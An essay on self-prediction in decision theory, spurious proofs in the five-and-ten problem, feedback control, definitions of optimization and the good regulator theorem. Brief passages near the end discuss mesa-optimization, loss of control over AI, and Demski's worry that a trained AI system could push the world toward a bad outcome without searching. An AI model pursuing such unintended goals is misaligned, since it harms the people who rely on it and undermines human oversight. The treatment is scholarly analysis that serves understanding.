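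Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The diner agrees on a price for a bet that pays $10 if she orders red, without any idea whether she will buy or sell it, so the bet gives her no motive to order either wine. If her probability for red is 0.7 and the price is $6, buying has an expected gain of $1 and selling an expected loss of $1. Both are zero only at a price of $7. If she judges such agreements by their worst expected result, her willingness to sign at $7 reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will get.

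### Levi's version and his reply

Levi treated the wine and the bet as a single decision. Suppose that a bet on white costs $9 and pays $10. The diner, who still prefers white by $4, then has four options, with these values in dollars:

| | Takes the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Orders white | 5 | 4 |
| Orders red | −9 | 0 |

Her best option is to order white and take the bet. The same is true at any price below $10, and at $10 she loses nothing by taking it. Her fair betting rate for white is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order white, and by the weak thesis red is no longer available to her. A chooser's only options would then be the best ones, and rules of rational choice would never exclude anything. Levi considered this unacceptable, so he denied that she has probabilities for her options.

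Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, the diner may refuse to pay $10 for the bet if she isn't sure what she will order.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that this doubt doesn't arise in the example. The diner controls both the order and the bet, so if she chooses white with the bet, she will get both. Considering a bet alone assumes that she isn't deciding about the wine, and Levi never denied that she could have probabilities then. He also explains that his conclusion is conditional. She could assign probabilities to her options without contradicting herself, but she couldn't use them to calculate expected utilities, so they would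 be useless for her decision.

Levi's reply succeeds against the motorist example. But if the diner can win the bet whenever she likes, the price she accepts reflects how much control she has rather than how likely she thought she was to choose white. Levi's argument still depends on the premise that betting rates are probabilities, and bets on one's own acts give us good reason to reject that premise.

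Hájek also attacks the steps that don't depend on betting. He argues that a rational person need not be certain of being rational. Even someone who is certain of choosing the best option may not yet know which one it is, and people deliberate partly to find out. If an ideal reasoner saw the answer at once, there would be no deliberation to crowd out prediction. He also rejects the weak thesis in the form Levi needs, because a diner who is certain she will order white wine can still order red.

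### Whether such probabilities are any use

Spohn had a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. To compare options, a person needs to know what each would lead to and how good that would be, but not how likely they are to choose it. Joyce accepted this point. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he calls it a fallacy to reason that one is likely to do something and therefore should do it. But he thought that probabilities of one's own acts are harmless, because they cancel out in both causal and evidential decision theory.

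Rabinowicz thinks assigning probabilities to one's own acts can even help, because people with limited time may reasonably give less thought to an option they are unlikely to choose. These probabilities also explain why some decisions are unstable. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to another city, and Death, who predicts people well, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to be. As the man leans toward fleeing, he becomes more confident that Death is in the other city, which gives him a reason to stay. Leaning toward staying then gives him a reason to flee.

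Brian Skyrms built a general model of deliberation from this kind of revision, in which a person keeps raising the probability of options that look better than the current mixture until the probabilities settle. Hájek cites the model as proof that act probabilities can play a role in decision theory. Spohn objected, in private correspondence with Rabinowicz, that a theory of how people deliberate differs from a theory of which choice is rational. That seems fair, but it gives no reason to forbid act probabilities.

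### Resolutions that may fail

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply published alongside Hájek's paper, Vavova argues that Hájek misses the most plausible version of the thesis by using examples such as ordering wine, which is easy once one has decided. She borrows a case from Berislav Marušić in which someone who has kept 30% of past exercise resolutions is considering training for a marathon. Expecting to succeed would go against the evidence, but it is hard to resolve sincerely to do something one expects not to do. People who never made such resolutions could hardly marry or quit smoking.

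Vavova compares this runner with another, who trains reliably but has only a 30% chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But Vavova argues that the runners themselves should see their chances differently, because sticking to the training is up to the runner and winning the lottery isn't. A runner who treats her own effort like a lottery draw is making a mistake, and may fail because of it. The statistics are still useful for planning. A smoker who knows how often people relapse can arrange support and avoid quitting during a stressful month. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates predicting one's own choice but doesn't make it impossible.

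It is less clear what probability the runner should end up with. Vavova suggests that it might be more favorable than the statistics imply, or that the statistics might be weaker evidence when success is up to the runner. The problem with both suggestions is that the earlier resolutions were also up to the runner, and 70% of them failed. Her argument is more convincing as advice about what to do with a forecast than as a reason to change it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) reaches a similar compromise, rejecting a complete ban on using self-predictions in deliberation but holding that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still carries some weight, even for people who expect to fall short.

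### Liu and Price on what is left

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower version of the thesis. They first argue that it is not unusual for a person to have no probability for something. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would now be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. If deliberating is a way of updating one's view of what one will do, we should expect a similar gap while a person deliberates.

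Liu and Price find a deeper reason in the work of Richard Moran, who pointed out that people answer the question "Do I believe it will rain?" by thinking about the weather, not about themselves. Likewise, people usually answer "What am I going to do?" by thinking about what would be best to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guesthouse asking a guest, "Will you have toast, and do you expect to order toast today?" A guest who is still making up his mind can only treat the second question as a repeat of the first. His phone might predict the order from his past breakfasts, but he is the one responsible for it.

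On this view, a deliberating person can learn what he will do by deciding, as Hampshire and Hart thought, but can't settle the matter by consulting evidence about himself. Liu and Price allow that he may remember an earlier estimate, and they think whether to call it a probability he still holds is partly a question of terminology. The core of this view is hard to dispute, and Joyce had already accepted much of it when he called it a fallacy to do something because one is likely to do it. It restricts how people may use predictions of their own choices but doesn't stop them from having such predictions.

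### Predictions that make themselves true

In 1989, David Velleman offered an explanation of how deciding could produce knowledge without resting on evidence. He took an intention to be a kind of belief that causes its own truth. If a diner comes to believe "I'll have the red", her belief will cause her to order red, and if she had come to believe "I'll have the white", she would have ordered white. She would be right either way, so her prior evidence doesn't oblige her to believe one rather than the other. Velleman called this epistemic freedom. It concerns what a person is entitled to believe, so she could have it even if physics had already determined her order.

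Beliefs about one's abilities can also be self-fulfilling. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives an example in which some people think they are competent and so work at improving, while others think they are incompetent and don't bother. Both beliefs come true, so each is a fixed point, a prediction that is still accurate after it has affected what happens.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, built a decision theory on this idea with Scott Garrabrant and others. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* dates his account of it to November 2023. He calls it FixDT, for fixed-point decision theory. Let f(p) be the probability that an event would have if the agent gave it probability p. The agent then follows two rules:

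- It may adopt only a prediction with f(p) = p.
- Among those predictions, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot's motor turns on with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where p is the probability the robot assigns to the motor turning on. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. A robot that prefers the motor to be on will predict that it will turn on, and the motor then turns on. FixDT needs no separate list of actions, because an action is an event that depends on the agent's prediction in this way. The first rule prevents the robot from adopting a pleasant prediction that would turn out false.

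The robot still has to learn which events respond to its predictions, and Demski thinks this is a serious obstacle. With the motor above, a prediction of 0.6 leads to a true probability of about 0.65, and a prediction of 0.65 leads to about 0.72, so the robot's predictions move toward 1 as it learns from experience. Predictions a little below 1/2 likewise move toward 0. The robot can therefore learn the fixed points at 0 and 1, but its predictions move away from the one at 1/2.

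It can also get stuck at 0. Suppose the robot puts a lot of weight on the false hypothesis that the motor stays off whatever the robot predicts. It predicts "off" and the motor stays off. The true hypothesis gives the same forecast when the robot predicts "off", so the observation never counts against the false one. The robot keeps making accurate predictions and never finds out that it could have turned the motor on.

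### Someone who defies predictions

Other choosers make every announced prediction inaccurate. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell describes a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its output. Her example includes Bob, a rebel. If Bob sees a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if he sees a lower probability, he does. In the notation above, f(p) is 0 when p is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so f(p) never equals p.

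The note derives a contradiction from three assumptions: one process always predicts accurately, another always does the opposite of what it hears predicted, and someone connects the two. The halting problem in computer science has a similar structure, and people conclude from it that the perfect predictor doesn't exist. When a time traveler tries to kill his own grandfather, they conclude instead that the one defying the prediction, here the traveler, must fail. Askell finds it implausible that Bob could never defy a prediction made by someone else. She is also dissatisfied with the idea that the machine would happen to break down every time, so she is willing to accept that some choices are unpredictable even given full information about the chooser.

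The problem comes from showing Bob the prediction. Researchers who know that he will see "70%" can confidently predict that he will refuse, as long as they don't show him this second prediction. FixDT excludes Bob by requiring f to be continuous. If his chance of acting instead fell steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 around p = 1/2, f would have a fixed point there, but Bob would be choosing partly at random.

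Bob is also an exception to Joyce's remark about fallacies. If he enjoys surprising people, their expectations affect how much he will enjoy each option, which makes "They think I'll do it, so I won't" a good reason.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program that can read its own source code may be able to work out what it will do before it does it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this ability can lead the program to make an obviously bad choice. In the paper's example, an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about the money. If it knows that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and the usual formula for P(outcome | takes $10) gives 0/0. Using proofs instead of probabilities doesn't remove the problem.

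The agent is a short program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y," with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, since the $10 is worth more. But the statement P, "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0," has this form, with x = 5 and y = 0.

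1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this, because it only requires reading the two programs.
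6. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
7. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Everything the agent proves is true. Because it doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is vacuously true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million". The mistake is to use such a conditional to predict what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, and note that more searching doesn't help, since the agent's choice makes the statement true. They admit that they biased the example toward this outcome by having the agent take $10 by default and $5 if it finds a proof. Without that bias, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent searches. LessWrong also lists an earlier example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs, which Vladimir Slepnev posted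 in March 2012.

One repair is the chicken rule. As a comment in *Issue with the 5 10 problem* explains, an agent with this rule takes the $10 as soon as it proves that it will take the $5. If there were a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields $0, the agent could combine it with an easy proof, from the world's program, that taking the $10 yields $10. The two would show that the agent doesn't take the $10, and so takes the $5. The rule would then make it take the $10, and its proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore can't contain the spurious proof, as long as the agent searches far enough to apply the rule before acting on P. In effect, the chicken rule builds Levi's weak thesis into the program, because the agent can't rule out any option before it chooses.

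Agents that use probabilities need a different fix. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses an agent whose probabilities come from a simulated betting market. A trader in that market can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent then avoids the action, nobody can test the claim, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet again. The proposed remedy is to make the agent take every action at random with a small probability, so that it has some record of what happens. However, the agent then sometimes takes the $5 for no good reason. Its records also come from random actions, which may not show what would happen if it took the same actions deliberately, for instance when someone else is predicting its decisions.

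*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent compare copies of itself, each altered to take a particular action at this decision. The agent can prove that the copy altered to take the $10 gets $10 without considering whether it will take the $10 itself. Altering a copy amounts to intervening on the agent's output, so this approach recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory does. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should take only the opaque box will want a different solution.

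## Control and optimisation

A thermostat keeps a room at the temperature someone has chosen without reasoning, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong by reasoning about its own action. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the target, and responds in a way that reduces the difference.

Suppose the target is 20°C, and every ten minutes the heater warms the room by half of the remaining difference. If T is the current temperature, the next one is

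T + k × (20 − T), with k = 1/2

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C, and each burst of heat raises the room's temperature by half the remaining difference. A room that starts at 16°C warms to 18°C, then 19°C, then 19.5°C. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15°C, the difference is now 5 degrees, so the next burst adds 2.5 degrees. The thermostat doesn't need to detect the open window. Most household thermostats only switch a heater on and off, but they also rely on comparing the room's temperature with the target.

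In engineering, control means bringing a quantity to a target, or keeping it there, by actions that respond to its deviation from the target. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used the engineers' term negative feedback for signals that correct such deviations. They thought a target-seeking torpedo had a purpose in this sense but a clock did not, because a clock's movement, though orderly, does not work toward a final state.

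Feedback can also fail by correcting too much. If the device can cool as well as heat, and k is 2.5, the room goes from 16°C to 26, then 11, then 33.5. Rosenblueth and his coauthors compared such swings to those of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

### Controlling without forecasting

The only temperature in the thermostat's formula is the current one, so the thermostat responds the same way whether a cold front or a heat wave is coming. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this non-predictive feedback and gave the example of an amoeba, which follows a moving source without anticipating its path. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be, so its feedback is predictive.

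Their paper came out of a forecasting project. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. Gunners needed the forecast because they couldn't steer a shell after firing it, whereas a thermostat can do without one because it can correct the temperature again every ten minutes.

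A weather forecaster, by contrast, forecasts without controlling. If she predicted 20°C and then measures 16°C, she has the same 4-degree gap as the thermostat. The thermostat closes the gap by warming the room, but she closes it by revising how she forecasts, which is like correcting the list rather than the basket in the shopping list example.

### Rewiring the thermostat

Levine proposes connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. With k = 1/2 again, and an air conditioner that cools the room by as much as the heater would have warmed it, the temperatures are:

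| Time | With the heater | With the air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16°C | 16°C |
| 10 minutes | 18°C | 14°C |
| 20 minutes | 19°C | 11°C |
| 30 minutes | 19.5°C | 6.5°C |

The thermostat follows the same rule in both columns. Each response multiplies the gap by 1 − k with the heater and by 1 + k with the air conditioner. With the air conditioner, the thermostat increases the cooling as the room gets colder.

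An agent, as defined earlier, would act differently if its actions had different effects. The thermostat does not meet this definition, because its output stayed the same when the rewiring reversed the effect of that output. Its response is fixed. The person who installed it knew that a heater warms rooms, and the thermostat works only as long as the device connected to it does so.

A slightly better device could check whether the gap had grown after its last response and, if so, reverse its rule. With the air conditioner, it would then cool the room when it was hot instead of when it was cold. But it would also reverse its rule if someone opened a window and the gap grew as a result. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish the effects of its own output from other causes of temperature change. Levine argues that a system that kept succeeding through such rewirings would need a world model,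 and versions of this claim have been proved as theorems.

### Optimization in bits

Optimisation is a broader idea than control. Roughly, it is a process that starts from any of many points and reliably ends in a small set of outcomes ranked high by some measure. Two well-known attempts to make this precise give different answers in some simple cases.

The first is by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes and asks what share of them are at least as good as the one that occurred:

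Optimization in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

A padlock with ten two-way switches has 1,024 settings. If only one setting opens it, opening it scores −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. When some outcomes are more likely than others, one can replace the share of outcomes with the probability of doing at least this well by default.

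A high score doesn't show that anything was optimizing. Someone who sets the switches at random and happens to open the lock also scores 10 bits. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if one assumes a preference for exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore adds two conditions. Describing the system as pursuing a goal must make its later behavior easier to predict, and there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. A coin that always comes up heads fails the second condition, because "it always comes up heads" is a better description than one that gives the coin a goal.

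The score measures how small the target was, which can differ greatly from how hard it was to hit. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post compares two ways of producing ten million bits. In the first task, no two neighboring bits may be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more sequences qualify, so the harder task gets the lower score. The reply is that the first task looks easy only because we can see the pattern. If we could only submit sequences and learn whether they passed, it would be the harder one. This is a fair defense of the score as a measure of the target, but it implies that the score doesn't measure effort. Another reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. Even if the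 AI vaporizes the coin and builds a huge structure around a star to make sure it's gone, it scores about 1 bit.

The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores about 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to account for these differences by using utilities, measured upward from the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome with zero probability to the list can then make the score arbitrarily low.

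### Movement toward a target

The second proposal concerns how a system reaches its outcome. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even after disturbances. He deliberately doesn't divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. For example, a building site and its workers form one system, which recovers when someone knocks down a wall at night because the workers rebuild it in the morning.

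His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the estimate rises to 1.004 and eventually to 1.4142. If someone overwrites it with 1.2 halfway through, it still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. The program doesn't recover from every number, although Flint describes it as doing so. A negative estimate leads to −√2, an estimate of zero stays at zero, and with this step size an estimate of 100 leads to larger and larger numbers. But Flint himself says that every basin of attraction has a boundary, and this one is still much larger than its target.

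A ball in a bowl also fits the definition. It ends up at the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, even if someone pushes it on the way. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If a barrier blocks the ball, the ball stops there, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift the ball over it. *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception* quotes a similar contrast from the psychologist William James. Air bubbles rising under an upturned jar stay pressed against the glass, but a frog that needs air will swim back down and search until it finds a way around the rim.

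The ball's score on Yudkowsky's measure depends on the default. If every position in the bowl counts equally, and the ball stops within the lowest thousandth of them, it scores about 10 bits. If the default includes gravity, the ball would have ended up there anyway and scores nothing. Yudkowsky's second condition excludes the ball in either case, because "it rolls downhill" is a better description. But this makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could describe a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention goals.

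### Bottle caps and chess programs

The bottle cap was Demski's idea, and Daniel Filan made it the standard counterexample to definitions of optimisation based on outcomes. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without one, so if optimising for something just means making it happen more than it otherwise would, the cap optimises for water in the bottle. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) notes that Yudkowsky's second condition excludes the cap, because it is simpler to describe it as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimiser. But he is uneasy about excluding it this way, because he wants to be able to tell whether a program optimises by inspecting it before anyone runs it, and someone who has the code can't use a definition that depends on our being unable to predict the program mechanically.

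Filan's other example is his liver, which is too complicated to dismiss with a short description. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, but it would be odd to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint answers that the optimizing system is the whole person together with the economy. He compares asking whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

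Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap for a better reason than Yudkowsky's does. If a water molecule gets outside the bottle, nothing brings it back, so the basin is no larger than the target. The same reasoning seems to exclude a night guard whose only job is to stop thieves from breaking a vase, since the guard can't mend a broken one. The definition includes the guard if the thieves' positions count as part of the state, because the system then moves from many states, with thieves at various windows, to a few in which they have gone. Including the guard seems right, but the result depends heavily on the choice of states, which the definition leaves to whoever applies it.

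A chess program is a clear case of optimisation, yet neither definition fits it well. If a win, a draw and a loss count equally, any win scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whether the opponent is a beginner or a world champion. If the default is random play, and random moves would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, a win against that opponent scores about 20 bits. The second figure is more sensible, but it depends on the choice of default. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* shows that using the optimiser's absence as the default can give the wrong result. Suppose Filan is playing Go well, and a famous master is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, even though he is trying to win.

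Filan thinks Flint's definition classifies the Go player correctly, at least against a weaker opponent. But a chess program playing a much stronger opponent has no tendency to reach winning positions, so the program, the opponent and the board are not an optimizing system aimed at a win for the program. The program still runs the same search for good moves that it runs against a beginner.

### Selection and control

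One could instead define an optimizer by what happens inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. By this definition, a chess program is an optimizer regardless of its opponent. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it is.

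Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this covers only one of two quite different things. In selection, a process tries many candidates, gets a score for each and outputs one. An unsuccessful candidate wastes only the time spent checking it. In control, a process acts on a single history. A heat-seeking missile flies one path, and each turn it makes affects which later turns are possible.

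The distinction helps explain why the measure in bits works well in some cases and badly in others. In selection, the candidates and their scores are given, so the share that scores at least as well as the one chosen is a matter of fact. Keeping the best of n random candidates yields roughly log₂ n bits, so each doubling of n adds about one bit. For the missile, one has to imagine the paths it didn't take, decide how likely each would have been, and guess its target.

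Many systems combine selection and control. In an actual game, a chess program makes one move at a time and can't take any back, so it is a controller. To choose each move, it considers many candidates on an internal board, which is selection. We can therefore judge its choices by how good they are according to its own model or by what happens in the game. If the model is wrong, a choice can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

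The border between selection and control is hard to draw. Demski considers saying that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. This correctly puts slot machines under control, because each losing play costs money even if the machines never change. But natural selection tests variants on living animals, where every step matters, and he is sure that it belongs with selection. He suspects that the two may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused. The distinction still seems useful, because a definition of optimisation that requires search would leave out a plant, which grows toward light and around obstacles without any apparent search or explicit target. Demski worries that a trained AI system could similarly push the world toward a bad outcome without ever searching for a plan.

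### What training optimizes

Training a neural network is selection, because it tries many versions of the parameters and developers care about the final network. Very few parameter settings predict text as well as those of a trained language model, so training achieves a huge number of bits of optimization. Those bits measure what the training process did. They don't show that the model optimizes anything when it runs, just as a bottle cap's good design doesn't show that the cap optimizes anything.

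A manufacturer could try many values of the thermostat's k in a simulated room and keep k = 1, which closes the gap in a single step. The finished thermostat is a product of this search but does no searching itself. It also copes no better with changes in what its output does. When connected to the air conditioner, it doubles the gap every ten minutes, whereas the earlier thermostat multiplied it by 1.5.

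Flint's test gives the same result for a simple predictor. If someone changes some of a network's parameters during training, further training will usually repair the damage, but nothing repairs it once developers have frozen the parameters. Flint says that a network that recognizes faces in a single pass from input to output is an AI system but not an optimizing one. The same seems true of a language model that computes one set of probabilities for the next token.

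That doesn't cover the case where a scaffold runs the model repeatedly. A coding agent may run tests, edit the program and repeat until the tests pass. If someone undoes one of its edits, the test will fail and the agent will make the edit again. The model, the scaffold and the files then form an optimizing system by Flint's definition, even though the model's parameters never change. The network could also carry out a search internally, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls mesa-optimization. Yudkowsky distinguished the optimizing that Deep Blue's programmers did once from the optimizing that the chess computer did in every game. A language model is certainly the result of the first kind, but one has to examine how it runs to find out whether it does any of the second.

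### Control over AI

People who worry about losing control over AI usually don't use "control" to mean feedback. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this discussion leaves the term undefined, and they define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wants to win the lottery isn't in control either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

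By this definition, a thermostat is not in control of anything, because it doesn't set its own target. The person who turns the dial is in control and uses the thermostat and the heater to get the result. Control requires four things: a feedback loop, the ability to set and change goals, subordinate goals that don't work against the main ones, and what the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the system. For example, a heater that is too small for a cold winter can't keep a room at 20°C, however good the thermostat is.

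Chin and colleagues' definition is about whether people can still get what they want, while most of the earlier definitions they review are about whether people can constrain an AI system. Under their definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, judges may no longer be able to decide cases reliably, even though no AI system is trying to run the courts.

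This is an advantage, since a definition limited to an AI system taking over would miss such cases. But the definition also counts a great deal as losing control. A flood of forged paper documents would qualify, and the account allows that such losses were possible long ago. What counts as plausible or reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. On this account, an AI system can count as setting goals if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. Applying that part of the account requires distinguishing goal-directed behavior from a fixed response like the thermostat's, and the two can look the same until someone changes the wiring.

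## Whether effective action requires a predictive model

A thermostat holds a room at 20°C without forecasting anything. Researchers have long disagreed about whether more capable systems can also do without a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without an internal model of its surroundings. The opposing view, which goes back to cybernetics, is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

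### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, gave the cybernetic view its slogan and offered a proof. In their setup, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out their probabilities are:

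H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z)

The entropy of the outcomes is zero if the same outcome always occurs. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that makes this entropy as low as possible chooses its action R from the state S of the system by a fixed rule h, so that R = h(S).

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a building's regulator can heat, do nothing or cool. If it heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days, the building might stay at 20°C every day, which would give its temperature an entropy of zero. Now suppose there are two equally good heaters, one gas and one electric. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them on cold days is just as successful, but it doesn't follow a fixed rule.

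The proof removes such coin tosses. A regulator that chose at random between two actions with different outcomes could lower the entropy by favoring the action whose outcome was already more common. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy therefore chooses at random only between actions that lead to the same outcome, like using either of the two heaters. Always using the gas heater would make the regulator simpler without changing any outcome.

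Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model because its actions correspond to the system's states through the rule h. They concluded that designers of regulators must build models and that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. They knew the coin-tossing regulator was an exception but described such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

A more serious objection is that a fixed rule from states to actions is just a deterministic policy, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that such a policy can be trivial. If a cellar stays at 12°C in any weather when left alone, the best regulator does nothing every day, and under the theorem this counts as a model of the weather. But nobody could use that rule to predict tomorrow's temperature or the effect of heating the cellar. Low entropy also means only that the outcome is steady,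 so a regulator that reliably freezes the pipes scores as well as one that keeps the building comfortable.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice, such as that the regulator can respond to the exact state of the system. People still use the slogan, though. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model. It attributes one even to a thermostat, but denies that this makes the thermostat conscious.

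### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what counts as having a model. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment never leave some set of acceptable situations once they are in it. An observer can then attribute a belief to each state of the agent. If a heater is on only while the room is between 18°C and 20°C, the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently with what the agent senses and does.

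Every good regulator has a model in the sense that an observer can attribute beliefs to it. Even a doorstop meets this standard. It has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay there. A detective ruling out suspects, by contrast, has beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases, and conclude that designers don't always need to start by building a model. This seems to be the right way to defend the claim that every good regulator has a model, but because the theorem also covers doorstops, it can't show that a particular device has much information about its surroundings.

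An agent's success is better evidence that it has a predictive model if the agent has to choose different actions in many different situations. A doorstop, which has no such model, succeeds at only one job in one doorway.

### When an agent switches treatments

Richens and Everitt study agents that keep choosing well after someone changes their environment. Levine explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A works only on bacterial infections and treatment B only on viral ones. The agent wants to cure as many patients as possible but can't see which infection a patient has. B cures 60% of viral infections, and A cures an unknown share a of bacterial ones. An experimenter controls the share α of patients with a bacterial infection, and tells the agent what it is. The expected cure rates are:

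Treatment A: α × a  
Treatment B: (1 − α) × 0.6

An agent that always makes the better choice uses B when α is low and switches to A at the value of α where the two rates are equal. If it switches at α = 0.4, then 0.4 × a = 0.36, so a is 0.9. The experimenter learns how well A works by watching which treatment the agent picks.

A slightly worse agent gives a slightly worse estimate. An agent that doesn't switch until α = 0.42 acts as if A cured 83% of bacterial infections, and switching late lowers the cure rate by at most 3 percentage points. One that switches at 0.41 acts as if A cured 86% and loses at most 1.5 points, so halving the maximum loss roughly halves the error in the estimate.

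The same method can reveal what causes what. To test whether an earlier drug affects which infection patients have, the experimenter gives everyone the drug, then mixes these patients with others who all have viral infections. The agent still switches when 40% of all infections are bacterial. If it switches when drug-treated patients make up 80% of the mixture, 50% of them must have bacterial infections, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it switches when patients who didn't get the drug make up 50% of the mixture, 80% of them must have bacterial infections, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The agent's choices therefore imply that the drug lowers the share of bacterial infections from 80% to 50%.

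In the general proof, Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. They use local interventions, each of which fixes a variable, replaces its value with a function of that value (such as changing yes to no), or hides it from the agent. They also use random mixtures of these. The agent's regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, and the bound on δ has to hold under every such intervention. They prove three results for almost all problems of this kind:

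- If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all its probabilities exactly.
- If δ is small, they determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may be missing from it.
- Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can work out policies with low regret.

These assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones it never observes, although it learns which intervention is in force. Its decision can't affect the variables that determine the utility, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This second requirement excludes most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them.

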